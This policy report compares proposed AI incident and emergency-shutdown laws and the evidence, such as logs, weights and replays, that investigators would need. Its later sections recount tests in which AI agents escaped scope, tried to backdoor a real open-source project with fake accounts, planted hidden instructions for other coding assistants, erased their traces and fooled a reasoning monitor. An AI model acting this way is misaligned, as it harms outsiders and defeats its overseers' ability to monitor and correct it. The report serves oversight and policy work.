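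Ortega's proposal also differs from aviation practice by letting one agency both investigate an incident and order every relevant developer to change its procedures. In aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and a separate agency makes the rules. Combining the two powers would get lessons into practice sooner, but a company may be less frank with an investigator who can also regulate it.

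### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act*, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in the U.S. House in July 2026, would give its powers to the secretary of homeland security, acting through the cybersecurity agency CISA.

The bill covers AI systems whose development used computing power that would cost more than $100 million at cloud prices. It applies to companies that either operate such a system or build one into their own, and that also offer the technology to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Unlike the state reporting laws, the bill includes some operators that did not train the model themselves. The secretary could adjust the definitions every year.

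Four kinds of event count as a "covered incident":

- Something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut a system down.
- A system's unintended behaviour kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage.
- A system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- A system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

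Only the second requires any harm. But the deadline is slow, since the company has 15 days to report after it becomes aware of the incident. If an agent doing ordinary coding work copied a model's weights to a rented server, this would probably count as loss of control. The developer's report would be due on day 16, six days after the hospital patient in the earlier example died.

The secretary could act sooner on information from other sources. The secretary would first have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence and determine that a covered incident had occurred. The secretary could then order the company to cut off users, shut the system down or take another proportionate step. The company would then have to preserve the system's weights and telemetry as soon as practicable, notify users and operators, and confirm that it had complied.

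The company could petition the secretary within 48 hours to reconsider the order, but the petition would not pause the order and would fail if the secretary did not decide within five days. The company would also have 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review the order. These terms could be harsh if a mistaken order made a company switch off its main product. They are much easier to justify for orders to preserve files, because keeping a file costs little and nobody can restore a deleted one.

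The bill's preservation duty should start earlier. It begins only with an order, so it would not stop engineers from wiping machines before one arrived.

#### Could officials read what a company preserves?

No provision gives officials the preserved material outright. Once the company confirms that it has complied, the secretary must verify this "through audit, telemetry, on-site inspection, or other forensic review". An inspector could check that the logs still existed and that nobody had altered the weights. If the order was to stop a group of agents, the inspector might also have to read recent logs to confirm that none were still running. But a company could reasonably object if the inspector studied months of older logs to find out why the agents had misbehaved, because the audit is meant to check compliance.

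The subpoena power would be more useful. The secretary could put people under oath and require testimony and "the production of documents". A court would probably count logs and test results as documents. A model's weights are much harder to describe that way, and the bill does not mention a right to run the model. Officials could therefore probably read the logs and question the engineers, but could do little with the weights except make sure they were safe.

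The secretary could use this power without an order, including on companies that the bill does not require to maintain a kill switch. In July the secretary could have questioned every large developer at once, on the ground that officials needed to know whether a covered incident had occurred. The secretary could also have subpoenaed a company that rented servers to the agents. The bill sets no deadline for answering a subpoena and no special procedure for challenging one, so a determined company could still delay its answer.

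A company would risk a much larger fine for deleting its logs than for keeping them but refusing to hand them over. Breaking the rules on emergency orders, including the preservation duty, could bring a fine of up to $20 million a day. Other violations, which would presumably include refusing a subpoena, could bring a fine of up to $2 million a day.

Even the smaller amount is far more than the state reporting laws allow, and a month at the higher rate would total $600 million. But the secretary must first give the company notice and a chance to be heard. The bill also excuses minor violations that a company corrects within 30 days. Lawyers might argue that producing records a week late is a minor violation, although a week's delay could be critical in an emergency.

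#### The exclusion for testing

None of the four kinds of event counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Tom's Hardware pointed out that a repeat of the Hugging Face attack would therefore not appear to trigger the emergency authority, although the sponsors had cited that attack as a reason for the bill. The text is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure, so the sponsors could not have known the details when they drafted it.

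A government lawyer might still argue that the exclusion does not apply, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment and OpenAI's agents had left theirs by 8 July. OpenAI could reply that its agents were still working on test tasks, which might count as "other structured testing", a term the bill does not define. OpenAI could also say that the prototype was never a covered product, because the company had not offered it to anyone.

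Some exclusion for testing is necessary because testers try to provoke bad behaviour, and a company that had to report every time they succeeded might test less. The sponsors could end the exclusion when a system reaches anything outside the test environment. That would still protect contained testing while covering a repeat of what happened in July.

Supporters of the bill have made a commercial case for it. In a release from Rep. Lieu's office, Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, compared the bill to the brakes that allow a car to go fast. He argued that companies able to monitor their agents and shut them down will win customers that competitors cannot. His argument concerns control more than investigation, but good monitoring would also create the records an investigator needs.

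### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Anthropic (2026) had published a policy framework in June under which frontier developers would test their models for a defined set of catastrophic risks, and the bill puts parts of that framework into legal language.

The government would learn about those risks largely through independent evaluators, which would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess each developer and its models. The developer could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to report it to the department within 72 hours of completing the assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The department could seek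 to block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damages, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026).

The 72-hour limit apparently starts only when an assessment ends, so an evaluator who noticed something alarming on the first day of a month-long assessment could finish it before the 72 hours began. Periodic assessments are also a poor way to learn about an attack that begins between them.

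Critics doubted that the evaluators would be reliable. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, wrote that the draft would let evaluators certify themselves, whereas the FRONTIER Act would set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, expected evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, added that an evaluator chosen by the developer would probably be the government's only observer inside the company.

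That last objection seems the most serious for an emergency. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court with a detailed case separate from anything the evaluator had found. It would need logs, test results and perhaps witnesses, but none of these accounts of the draft describes a power to demand them.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the draft did not include everything the company wanted Congress to pass. Cimino wanted courts to be able to act quickly in an emergency, but said the power to halt a model also needed protection against abuse. The draft would leave the government's other national security powers and export controls in place, so officials could still try to get logs under section 705 of the Defense Production Act or export-control law. This reply is fair but incomplete, because both laws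 have gaps.

Hashim also praised parts of the draft, including its provisions on company security and containment failures, which he considered better than the FRONTIER Act's. Like that act, though, the draft would override the three state reporting laws. After the criticism, Anthropic promised to revise this part. Cimino said the company still favoured common federal standards for incident reporting, but wanted states to keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model.

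### California's recommendations

On 18 November 2026, California's government published recommendations that its Government Operations Agency had prepared with the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts. The recommendations would widen incident reporting and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). AI companies would also have to undergo independent testing at every stage of a model's training, development and deployment. The state also wants companies to be more transparent about using AI to do AI research, including any attempt to have a model design its own successor.

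Testing at every stage might help more in an emergency than wider reporting. It would cover internal models, which voluntary testing can miss. If outside testers had already examined OpenAI's prototype, someone outside the company would have known in July that it existed and roughly what it could do.

California has also started to address who the testers should be. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law that creates a framework for certifying organisations to assess AI models, shortly before his *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) commissioned the recommendations. Another law creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence. These laws could avoid some of the problems that critics foresaw with self-certified evaluators.

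However, the governor's announcement gives no reporting deadline, penalty or appeal, and does not specify whether testers would send their results to the state. It also lists no power to demand logs or question staff. Without such a power, officials would have to decide whether to shut down a system based largely on what its developer chose to tell them. The attorney general can already issue subpoenas, but was slow to do so after the Hugging Face attack.

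Lawmakers could still add such a power, because the recommendations need legislation. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). The simplest addition would let the Office of Emergency Services ask a developer follow-up questions and set a deadline for the answers.

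### Planning from what officials need to be able to do

Chatham House (2026), a research institute in London, argues that the present politics and economics of AI make international coordination nearly impossible. It therefore wants states and companies to prepare for an AI-driven crisis and work out how they could use its aftermath to coordinate. The same preparation makes sense within one country, since a crisis may create support for new powers while leaving no time to draft them well.

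Most of these proposals seem to start with an instrument, such as a kill switch or an audit, and then add some access to information. In capability-based planning, by contrast, planners first decide what officials must be able to do in any serious incident, then work out which powers, people and equipment each task requires. The same list can be used for an escaped agent, a stolen model or a criminal using an ordinary product.

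One such task is tracing an attack to a developer within a day. Officials would need to question every likely developer at once, and developers would need to be able to search their logs quickly. The subpoena in the AI Kill Switch Act might allow such questioning, but the notice system in Ortega's design would not, because it begins when a developer discovers its own incident.

A legislature that considered only the developer's kill switch could easily overlook how officials would find copies of a model and keep evidence from disappearing. To find copies, officials would need answers from hosting companies as well as the developer. The law would also need to require companies to start preserving evidence when they discover an incident.

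These powers are also of little use without staff who can interpret what companies hand over. Ortega leaves aside whether an agency would have the technical skill to investigate. A draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, according to LawAI, but the act itself gives its new office no money.

The American government has taken this approach a long way in nuclear regulation. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission began keeping at least two of its own staff at every American nuclear plant. An inspector stationed at OpenAI might have connected the warning signs that different teams saw before the July attack, or might have accepted the same reassurances as the company's leaders. Stationing inspectors at AI developers would be an expensive experiment, and developers would have good reason to worry about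 their secrets, but the government would have someone who already knew whom to call in a crisis.

Planning this way is risky because a long enough list of tasks could justify almost any power. A power written for every kind of crisis is also easier to misuse than one written for a particular kind. Legislators can limit that risk by restricting when officials may use the power, for what purpose and for how long, as Australia's infrastructure law does.

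The table compares what officials could get under each proposal.

| Proposal | Incident reports | Logs | Evaluation results | Model or weights | Staff testimony |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | Possibly, as compelled "information" | Possibly, as compelled "information" | Possibly, as compelled "information" | Restriction of public access; access for officials unspecified | Unspecified |
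| Ortega's incident regime | Within 24 hours of discovery | Yes, once the threat is over | Yes, in the national security case and later | Black-box and some white-box access, once the threat is over | Not mentioned |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Within 15 days of awareness | Preserved after an order; probably open to subpoena | Probably open to subpoena | Weights preserved after an order; no clear right to test them | Yes, under oath |
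| Anthropic's draft bill | From evaluators, within 72 hours of completing an assessment that finds an imminent risk | No power reported | Evaluators' findings of imminent risk | Assessment by evaluators; no government access reported | No power reported |
| California's recommendations | Wider than now; no deadline given | Not mentioned | From independent testing; recipient not specified | Testing by independent organisations | Not mentioned |

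The five proposals most often leave out staff testimony, followed by access to logs. Only the AI Kill Switch Act clearly provides for testimony. Ortega alone proposes an explicit right to read logs, and that right would begin after the danger had passed. More of the proposals include access to the model, but usually for outside testers before an incident. None gives officials a clear right to test a model during an incident.

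## How would Britain's AI-agent incident clause work?

Britain's clause on AI agents would let ministers create emergency information powers by regulation, but nobody can use it to demand anything until they do. The clause is part of the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the rules on the computer systems behind essential services such as hospitals and power supply. If an American company's AI agent broke into a hospital's computers, regulations under the clause could let inspectors search the hospital, seize evidence and interview staff. It is much less certain that inspectors could do the same to the company.

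### How the clause got into the bill

The government introduced the bill in November 2025 without any provision on AI agents. In February 2026 Ben Spencer, a Conservative shadow minister, moved an amendment on incident reports, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* (2026). It would have required organisations to state in each report whether a machine-learning system had failed in a way new to their sector, even if someone had prevented the harm. In July senior lawmakers were still warning that the bill did not deal effectively with AI, according to MLex's *UK cyber bill ignores threats from AI, lawmakers warn*.

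Members of the House of Lords then proposed much stronger measures, which appear in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026). Baroness Kidron proposed adding AI products to the digital services that the bill regulates, to find out whether it already covered chatbots. Another of her amendments would have barred such products from the British market until AISI had checked that they could not, for example, evade shutdown. She and Lord Clement-Jones also proposed a power to shut down data centres and widely used AI systems in an emergency. A company that restarted without first reporting on the incident could have faced prosecution, and those responsible could have faced up to two years in prison.

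In September a minister refused to bring AI vendors into the bill's scope. The government's position changed on 12 October, when Narayan told Parliament that ministers were considering how the bill could deal with loss of control, near misses and learning from AI incidents. In a speech that day, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) recalled that Britain's early laws protecting child factory workers had achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 the state created an inspectorate, with four inspectors at first.

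The government tabled its amendment on 19 October, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, and the Lords agreed to it on 26 October, only two weeks after Narayan's statement. In *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the Cabinet Office had promised to work out the details with parliamentarians, technical experts and the organisations that would have to carry them out. Most of that work must happen after the Lords' vote.

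Smith complained that 26 October was likely to be the only real chance to examine the clause. The dates in UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) support the complaint. The Commons passed the bill on 16 June, and the Lords committee that reviews powers delegated to ministers reported on it on 21 July, three months before the clause existed.

The Lords added the clause, so the Commons must also agree to it. The wording could still change until both Houses agree on a text. By early December, there had been no news of royal assent, the final step in making a bill law.

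### What would set it off

The clause covers a compromise of computer systems that may be due to a loss of oversight or control of an AI agent. The word "may" matters in an emergency power because the cause of an attack is often unknown at first. If inspectors in July had needed proof that a developer had lost control, they would have had to wait until the 20th, when OpenAI recognised its own agents.

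A threshold this low could also cover a lot of ordinary crime. When a criminal uses an AI agent to steal passwords, the victim often can't tell whether the agent is following instructions or has gone beyond them. Almost any attack by an agent "may" therefore involve a loss of control, at least for the first few days. Regulations could require reasonable grounds for suspecting a loss of control, and could make inspectors stop using the special powers once they found that a person had been directing the agent all along.

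The trigger depends on what happened to the victim's systems and why. That seems better than the American AI Kill Switch Act, which excludes events during structured testing. An agent that escaped from a test and broke into a hospital's systems would compromise them just as much as a commercial product would. Ministers should avoid adding a testing exception in the regulations.

Near misses fit the trigger less well. Narayan wanted organisations to identify and report them, but an agent that repeatedly tries and fails to get into a water company's systems may not have compromised anything. The bill's general definition of an incident is wider because it includes events "capable of having" an adverse effect on a system. Baroness Neville-Jones proposed narrowing this to events likely to have one, which would have made it harder to learn from failed attacks.

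### What inspectors could do

Regulations could give inspectors powers to enter and search premises, seize evidence, carry out tests and interview people. They could also set penalties for those who do not cooperate. These powers would be formally stronger than those in most of the American proposals, which rely on companies to send what officials request. Inspectors could search for logs that a company had forgotten or chosen not to disclose.

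Inspectors could cause harm by seizing equipment carelessly. A compromised hospital server, for example, might also hold records that doctors urgently need. Copying its disks in full would usually preserve the evidence and let the hospital keep working, so regulations should make copying the normal method.

The Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 already let regulators demand information from operators of essential services and inspect them. The bill would also require a first notice within 24 hours of learning of a serious incident and a fuller one within 72 hours. A hospital's regulator could therefore find out a good deal about an incident without the new clause. The new powers would add most when the evidence was with a company that had never dealt with this kind of regulator.

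The government also plans duties to notify others and preserve evidence. Notification could help a great deal when several organisations share a weakness. If agents entered one hospital using its software supplier's password, every other hospital using that supplier would want to know within hours, well before anyone had identified the model responsible.

A preservation duty would help only if it began before staff wiped the machines. Hospital staff have even more reason than OpenAI's engineers did to wipe and rebuild machines quickly, because patients are waiting. The duty should start when staff first suspect that an agent is involved, and require them to copy a machine before rebuilding it unless the delay would endanger a patient.

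### What ministers have left for later

The clause leaves its definitions to regulations, including what counts as an AI agent and what counts as losing control of one. Many cases will depend on these definitions. Suppose a hospital's scheduling agent emails a thousand patient records to the wrong address because a manager wrote a confusing instruction. The hospital might call this a loss of control, while the company that supplied the agent would probably call it human error.

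Insurers face the same difficulty. The law firm Browne Jacobson's *When AI goes off-script* notes that insurers did not write current policies with fully autonomous systems in mind, so it is unclear whether the policies cover losses that an agent causes. In a dispute over a data breach at UK Biobank, a health research database, the parties argued about what triggered the cover, not the breach itself. Companies facing an inspection could spend days on a similar argument.

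Putting definitions in regulations makes sense because a description of AI agents from 2026 could be out of date by 2028, and ministers can replace regulations much faster than Parliament can pass another act. But search and seizure are serious powers, which Parliament normally examines line by line. Here the Lords approved the outline of a power without knowing exactly when officials could use it.

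Ministers must consult on the regulations, and Parliament must approve them. Parliament can normally only accept or reject regulations as a whole, so the consultation will be the best opportunity to change the details. It will also take time, and a major incident involving agents could easily happen before the regulations are ready. Officials would then depend on existing powers and whatever developers chose to tell AISI. The Cabinet Office warned that such an incident "could play out quicker and wider" than those governments are designed to handle.

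In the meantime, the government could include questions for hospitals, cloud companies and developers in the response plan it is drawing up with AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre, its cyber defence agency. Most of these questions would be useful even if the recipients didn't have to answer.

### Which companies it could reach

The bill mainly regulates organisations that provide essential services and some of the companies they depend on. Existing rules already cover hospitals, energy suppliers and water companies. According to Westminster Brief, the bill adds data centres above certain sizes, companies that manage large electricity flows to smart appliances, and large and medium managed service providers, which run other organisations' IT. The rules also apply to companies established abroad if they provide one of the newly covered services in Britain, as the law firm Travers Smith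 explains in *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*.

Smith argues that the clause would give the government power over AI companies anywhere in the world, including very broad discretion to inspect them, test their platforms and make them test their own models. She bases this on the bill's category of critical suppliers. If an energy company used an AI model, or built something on an openly downloadable one, she thinks the model and its developer could both fall within the bill.

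A regulator can designate an AI company as a critical supplier, but a customer's use of its model is not enough. The regulator must designate each supplier individually. The company must supply goods or services directly to a regulated organisation and rely on computer systems to do so. An incident affecting those systems must also be capable of disrupting the regulated service in a way likely to have a significant impact on the economy or daily life.

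A developer that sold a hospital group an agent for allocating beds might well meet this test. A developer whose chatbot helped staff draft letters probably would not, because the hospitals could write letters without it. If the hospitals bought the bed-allocation agent from a British software company that rented the agent's model from OpenAI, the software company would be the direct supplier and OpenAI might fall outside the category.

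Smith's example of an open model is weaker still. An energy company can download such a model and run it for years without any contact with the developer, so it is hard to see what the developer is still supplying. Inspectors would also gain little from designating the developer, because the energy company would have the logs and its own copy of the weights.

The government replies that the clause covers only regulated services and is not a general AI law. This is right in an important respect, because the clause would not require anyone to test a model before release, and an agent's attack on an ordinary shop would presumably not trigger it. Even the attack on Hugging Face might not have triggered it, unless Hugging Face provided a regulated service in Britain or the agents had also entered the systems of a company that did.

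However, limiting the clause to attacks on regulated services does not settle who must answer investigators' questions. An investigation that starts in a hospital may lead to a developer that has never sold the hospital anything. If only regulated companies have to cooperate, the government's description is accurate, but the investigation may stop before it reaches the cause. The investigation can continue if anyone with relevant evidence has to cooperate, and Smith is then closer to the truth about foreign developers. Ministers should choose between these options openly in the consultation.

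Smith also worries that new powers could leave Britain without models that its defenders need. She points to a flaw in PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, that someone discovered in October using OpenAI's tools. Government departments have also used frontier AI for defence, with 18 of them finding and fixing 1,352 vulnerabilities in two pilot programmes, according to Narayan. But officials could use this power only after an attack on a British essential service, so developers would have little reason to withhold their models.

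### The July attack, with a British hospital as the victim

Suppose the regulations had been in force in July 2026 with every power the clause allows, and OpenAI's agents had broken into the computers of a group of NHS hospitals instead of Hugging Face's. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents run code on the hospitals' servers and copy patient records. The hospitals inform their regulator on 16 July, the day Hugging Face announced its breach. They know that an autonomous agent got in but not whose it was.

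The incident would probably trigger the clause that day, because an agent had compromised a regulated service and someone might have lost control of the agent. Inspectors could then approach several organisations.

| Who | What they could produce | Could inspectors order them to? |
|---|---|---|
| The hospitals | Incident report, access logs, copies of affected machines, staff interviews | Yes |
| The hospitals' IT provider | Records of remote access, its own incident report, staff interviews | Yes, if it is a large or medium provider |
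| A data centre or cloud company serving the hospitals | Server and transfer records | Probably, if it meets the bill's thresholds |
| The maker of Artifactory, whose flaw let the agents out of OpenAI's test | Details of the flaw, a list of exposed customers | Probably not |
| OpenAI | Identity and instructions of the models, agents' logs, test results, access to the model, staff interviews | Only as a critical supplier, or if the regulations cover anyone with evidence |

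The first three could show inspectors most of what the agents had reached. But these organisations have different regulators. The Information Commission oversees managed service providers, Ofcom, the communications regulator, would oversee data centres, and a health authority oversees the hospitals. Unless one regulator took the lead, all three could interview the hospitals' staff separately about the same server.

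Reports could also fail to pass between them. In February, the Conservative MP Lincoln Jopp asked whether a hospital trust would also have to report an incident at its managed service provider (Hansard, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Fourth sitting) Debate*, 2026). In this example, the hospitals would have to report the incident themselves because the agents entered their systems. If the agents had reached only the provider and the hospitals had kept running normally, the health authority might not have heard about it at first.

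Another limit is that the maker of Artifactory could not easily count as a critical supplier to the hospitals, because it supplied OpenAI rather than them. Lord Birt proposed bringing software providers into the bill more generally, which suggests he thought it left many of them out.

Inspectors' work at the hospitals could still lead them to OpenAI. Hugging Face's investigation found the name of an OpenAI server, and the hospitals' records might have contained it too. If inspectors had found it by 18 July, they could have called OpenAI a day before agents took control of a cluster of its own machines. The call would have been worthwhile even if inspectors had no power to demand an answer.

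If OpenAI then refused to hand over its logs, inspectors might struggle to get them. Even if the NHS bought ChatGPT directly from OpenAI and a regulator had already designated the company as a critical supplier, OpenAI could argue that its duties concerned ChatGPT and that the research prototype behind most of the attack was unrelated to that contract. If the NHS bought nothing from OpenAI, inspectors could not use the critical supplier route. Designating the company after the attack would not help, because the test depends on what it supplies, not on what its agents have done.

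Powers of entry would not solve this either. Inspectors could visit a developer's London office, but if it is used for sales or research, it might hold none of the logs. British officials can't search a data centre in the United States on their own authority. They could fine the developer's British business if the regulations allowed it. They could also ask American officials for help, since the bill's planned limits on sharing information abroad would permit sharing with the United States.

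The European Commission has nearly the opposite problem, because it can demand logs and access from OpenAI but can't use the AI Act to question the hospital. If the same attack affected hospitals in Britain and Ireland, British inspectors and the Commission would each have a strong claim to evidence the other lacked.

Britain could close much of its gap by letting inspectors demand information from anyone who appears to hold evidence about a compromise of a regulated service. Each demand would cover only that incident and expire after a few weeks. Under such a rule, inspectors could have questioned every frontier developer on 16 July without having to show that any was a supplier. If the clause is too narrow to allow this rule, Parliament would have to amend it, which will be much easier before the bill becomes law.

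## Would investigators need the model's weights, or would logs and testing do?

An investigator who had the logs and could run the exact version of the model involved could answer most questions about an AI incident. A copy of the weights would add little to what the investigator could learn on the developer's own machines, and nobody could recover a leaked copy. Much of the evidence comes from a test that Britain's AISI ran in July 2026, in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the attack at AISI to find out why it happened. They learned a lot from transcripts and repeated runs, and none of their methods required the weights.

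### Six degrees of access

The table runs from the least access to the most. The times are rough estimates and assume that the developer cooperates.

| Access | Crisis question it helps answer | Skill and time needed | What a leak would cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents and evaluation results | What did the developer already know the model could do? | A specialist reader; hours to days | Trade secrets, hints about weak safeguards |
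| Logs and transcripts, including the model's written reasoning | Whose agent is it, what did it reach, and is it still active? | Security engineers with search tools; hours for first answers, weeks for a full account | Users' private data, stolen passwords, working attack methods |
| Black-box queries, with safeguards on and off | Could an ordinary user cause this? Would the model do it again? | Testers who know similar models; days, or months for a careful replay | Use of an unguarded model until the developer cancels the login |
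| Fine-tuning | What could a thief turn a stolen copy into? | Machine-learning engineers; days to weeks | Use of a model retrained to be more dangerous, until the developer cancels the login |
| White-box inspection on the developer's premises | Has someone altered the model? Does its internal activity fit the reasons it gave? | A small number of specialists; weeks | Secrets of the model's design |
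| A copy of the weights | The questions in the three rows above, if officials can't trust the developer to host the tests | All of the above, plus a secure cluster of machines | The whole model, permanently |

Documents are the quickest to hand over, but they cover only what the developer thought to test. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 before release and rated its behaviour as roughly comparable to that of an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. AISI later put both models through 100 simulated hacking exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 8% for Opus 4.8, although the older model often ran out of working memory before the end, so its true rate may be higher. An official who had read only the release documents would have had no warning of such a gap.

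Outside reviewers have faced the same limit. METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through its own misbehaviour, but found several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. For a review of another Anthropic risk report, METR read five passages left out of the public version and a draft of an internal review, and received answers to more than two dozen questions. Even such generous access to documents doesn't let a reviewer run missing experiments.

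Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new examples. It matters most after a theft, because a thief can use it to remove safeguards or restore abilities that the developer removed. In October, UK AISI tested open protein models whose developers had left dangerous material out of the training data. *Updates on AISI's work* reports that the safeguard worked but would not necessarily survive fine-tuning. Investigators could run the same kind of test on a stolen model without having its weights, if the developer let them submit training examples and query the fine-tuned model.

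### The attack during AISI's own test

The July exercise was a capture-the-flag challenge, in which an agent must retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. UK AISI had deliberately left internet access on and the developers' safeguards against hacking off. It ran the challenge 122 times with seven models, according to its *Incident Report*. On the morning of 28 July, its security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and stopped every run within an hour.

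They then searched all 122 runs, using software first and experts for the harder judgements. In ten runs they found 19 actions against real people or organisations that went beyond the test. Nine of those runs were among the 43 that used Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The tenth used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted a malicious change to an open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. It also planted hidden instructions meant to trick other people's AI coding assistants. The attempt lasted 34 hours, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026). The maintainer rejected the change, and AISI found no resulting harm.

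AISI was running the agents, so it already held their logs, an advantage few authorities would have. The public traces were much less reliable. When someone challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and rewrote the project's Git history, the record of who changed what. AISI and GitHub, the site that hosted the project, later removed what the agent had left behind. An investigator arriving after that would have had to rely on AISI's transcripts.

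But the transcripts alone weren't enough to establish why Mythos 5 did it. In its written reasoning, the model called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. It might have been mistaken about where the exercise ended, or looking for an excuse to continue. The difference matters in an emergency because a clear warning should stop a model that is merely mistaken.

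### Replaying it

An agent on a long task periodically fills its working memory, so it replaces the transcript with a summary and continues from there, a process called compaction. Järviniemi and colleagues made such a summary at the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious change. They removed misleading words such as "persona" and "sim", then added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test.

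The researchers let the model resume its task from each edited summary for up to 50 turns, while another AI system simulated the outside world's responses so that nothing reached the internet. Starting from the same summaries, they separately asked the model whether the attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the scope of the exercise. They ran 25 attempts at each of nine levels of evidence, or 225 per model, on ten models.

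After about four additions to the evidence, Mythos 5 usually answered correctly that the attack was out of scope and would harm someone. Yet with all 16 in place, it kept attacking, or preparing to attack, in every run. If it had simply been mistaken, it should have attacked less as the evidence grew. When the researchers then added a section headed DO NOT ATTACK to the summary, it continued in 3 of 25 runs. Across the ten models, the attack continued in 42% of all runs.

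Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of bad argument that models made about whether the maintainer was real. Mythos 5 often cited a file in the project meant for AI coding assistants, though many human programmers use such assistants. Sometimes it treated the year, 2026, as a sign that the world was fake. All the bad arguments supported the conclusion that let the model finish its task, which was that the maintainer was simulated. The researchers call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training had rewarded it, but they had too little information about Anthropic's training to check.

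Anthropic did have that information for four similar incidents from its own tests that it analysed in September. In one of them, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public store for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. The company searched its production models and training data for the source of the biased reasoning and didn't find a definitive cause. An authority should therefore not expect to find a root cause quickly, even with the weights and the full training records.

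Replays can still give responders useful answers. Anthropic paused a replay of its own Mythos 5 transcript near the harmful actions and inserted a reminder that only the named systems were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of runs when the reminder was the most recent message, but in only 40% when three more turns had passed. Responders dealing with a live agent should therefore cut off its access rather than rely on telling it to stop.

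These experiments are limited because models often suspect that a simulated environment is fake, and may then behave differently. AISI left GPT-6 Astra out of its main replay results for this reason. In the broader exercises, that model's reasoning described its tool results as fabricated in 89% of runs. If newer models keep getting better at spotting a simulation, replays will become less informative and the logs of the original event will matter more.

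### Why the exact version and the full record matter

AISI's 100 exercises also included Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5. The newer model tried to deliver malicious code in 0.3% of runs. An investigator who had only that model could have tested it for weeks and concluded that the July attack was a fluke. The comparison between the two models is hard to interpret, because the newer Claude models were much more likely to recognise that they were being tested.

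Developers replace models every few months and save many intermediate versions during training. One of Anthropic's four incidents involved an early version of Opus 4.6 that the company never sold, and an internal research model caused another. A preservation duty that covered only "the model" might therefore let a developer keep the wrong version. Testers already specify versions precisely. For example, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* identifies one of the four models it tested as a pre-release snapshot of Opus 4.5.

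To make a replay possible, a developer or operator would have to keep:

- the weights of the version that ran, even if a newer one has replaced it;
- its instructions and settings, including which safeguards were off;
- the software that connected the model to its tools;
- the complete transcript, with every tool result, every compaction summary and the unshortened reasoning;
- network logs, and copies of anything the agent left on outside sites before someone deletes it.

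The summaries are easy to overlook. In the AISI case, the original summary repeated the model's false description of the maintainer as a persona, so an investigator with only that summary would have started from the same error. In Anthropic's PyPI incident, the model's answers about real-world harm changed abruptly after one compaction. Nobody could study that change if the system had kept only the latest summary.

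Companies often show users a shortened version of a model's reasoning. AISI used the full version to analyse why models acted as they did, and Järviniemi and colleagues say they could not have understood the incident without it. A legal demand should therefore explicitly specify the full reasoning.

Storing all this costs little compared with running the model. Engineers can also keep it while shutting the model down, by stopping every copy and locking the files away. The exception is logs on compromised machines that engineers need to wipe.

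### Written reasoning is not a confession

Models do not always write down everything that influences them, so even a complete transcript may not show why an agent acted. In July, Anthropic described its first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September it had withdrawn that judgement and said it should not have made such strong claims about what its model believed based on the model's own statements.

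Anthropic had by then studied the reasoning more closely, rerun edited versions of the transcripts and examined the models' internal activity. In one experiment, it showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the tool results from the PyPI incident one at a time, without context, and the copies classified 79% of the results as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly identified the systems as real for only about 1% of its actions. The model could recognise the evidence, but had mostly explained it away or ignored it. A monitor that Anthropic had built to read models' reasoning would also have missed the PyPI attack, because the reasoning led it to conclude that no real system was involved.

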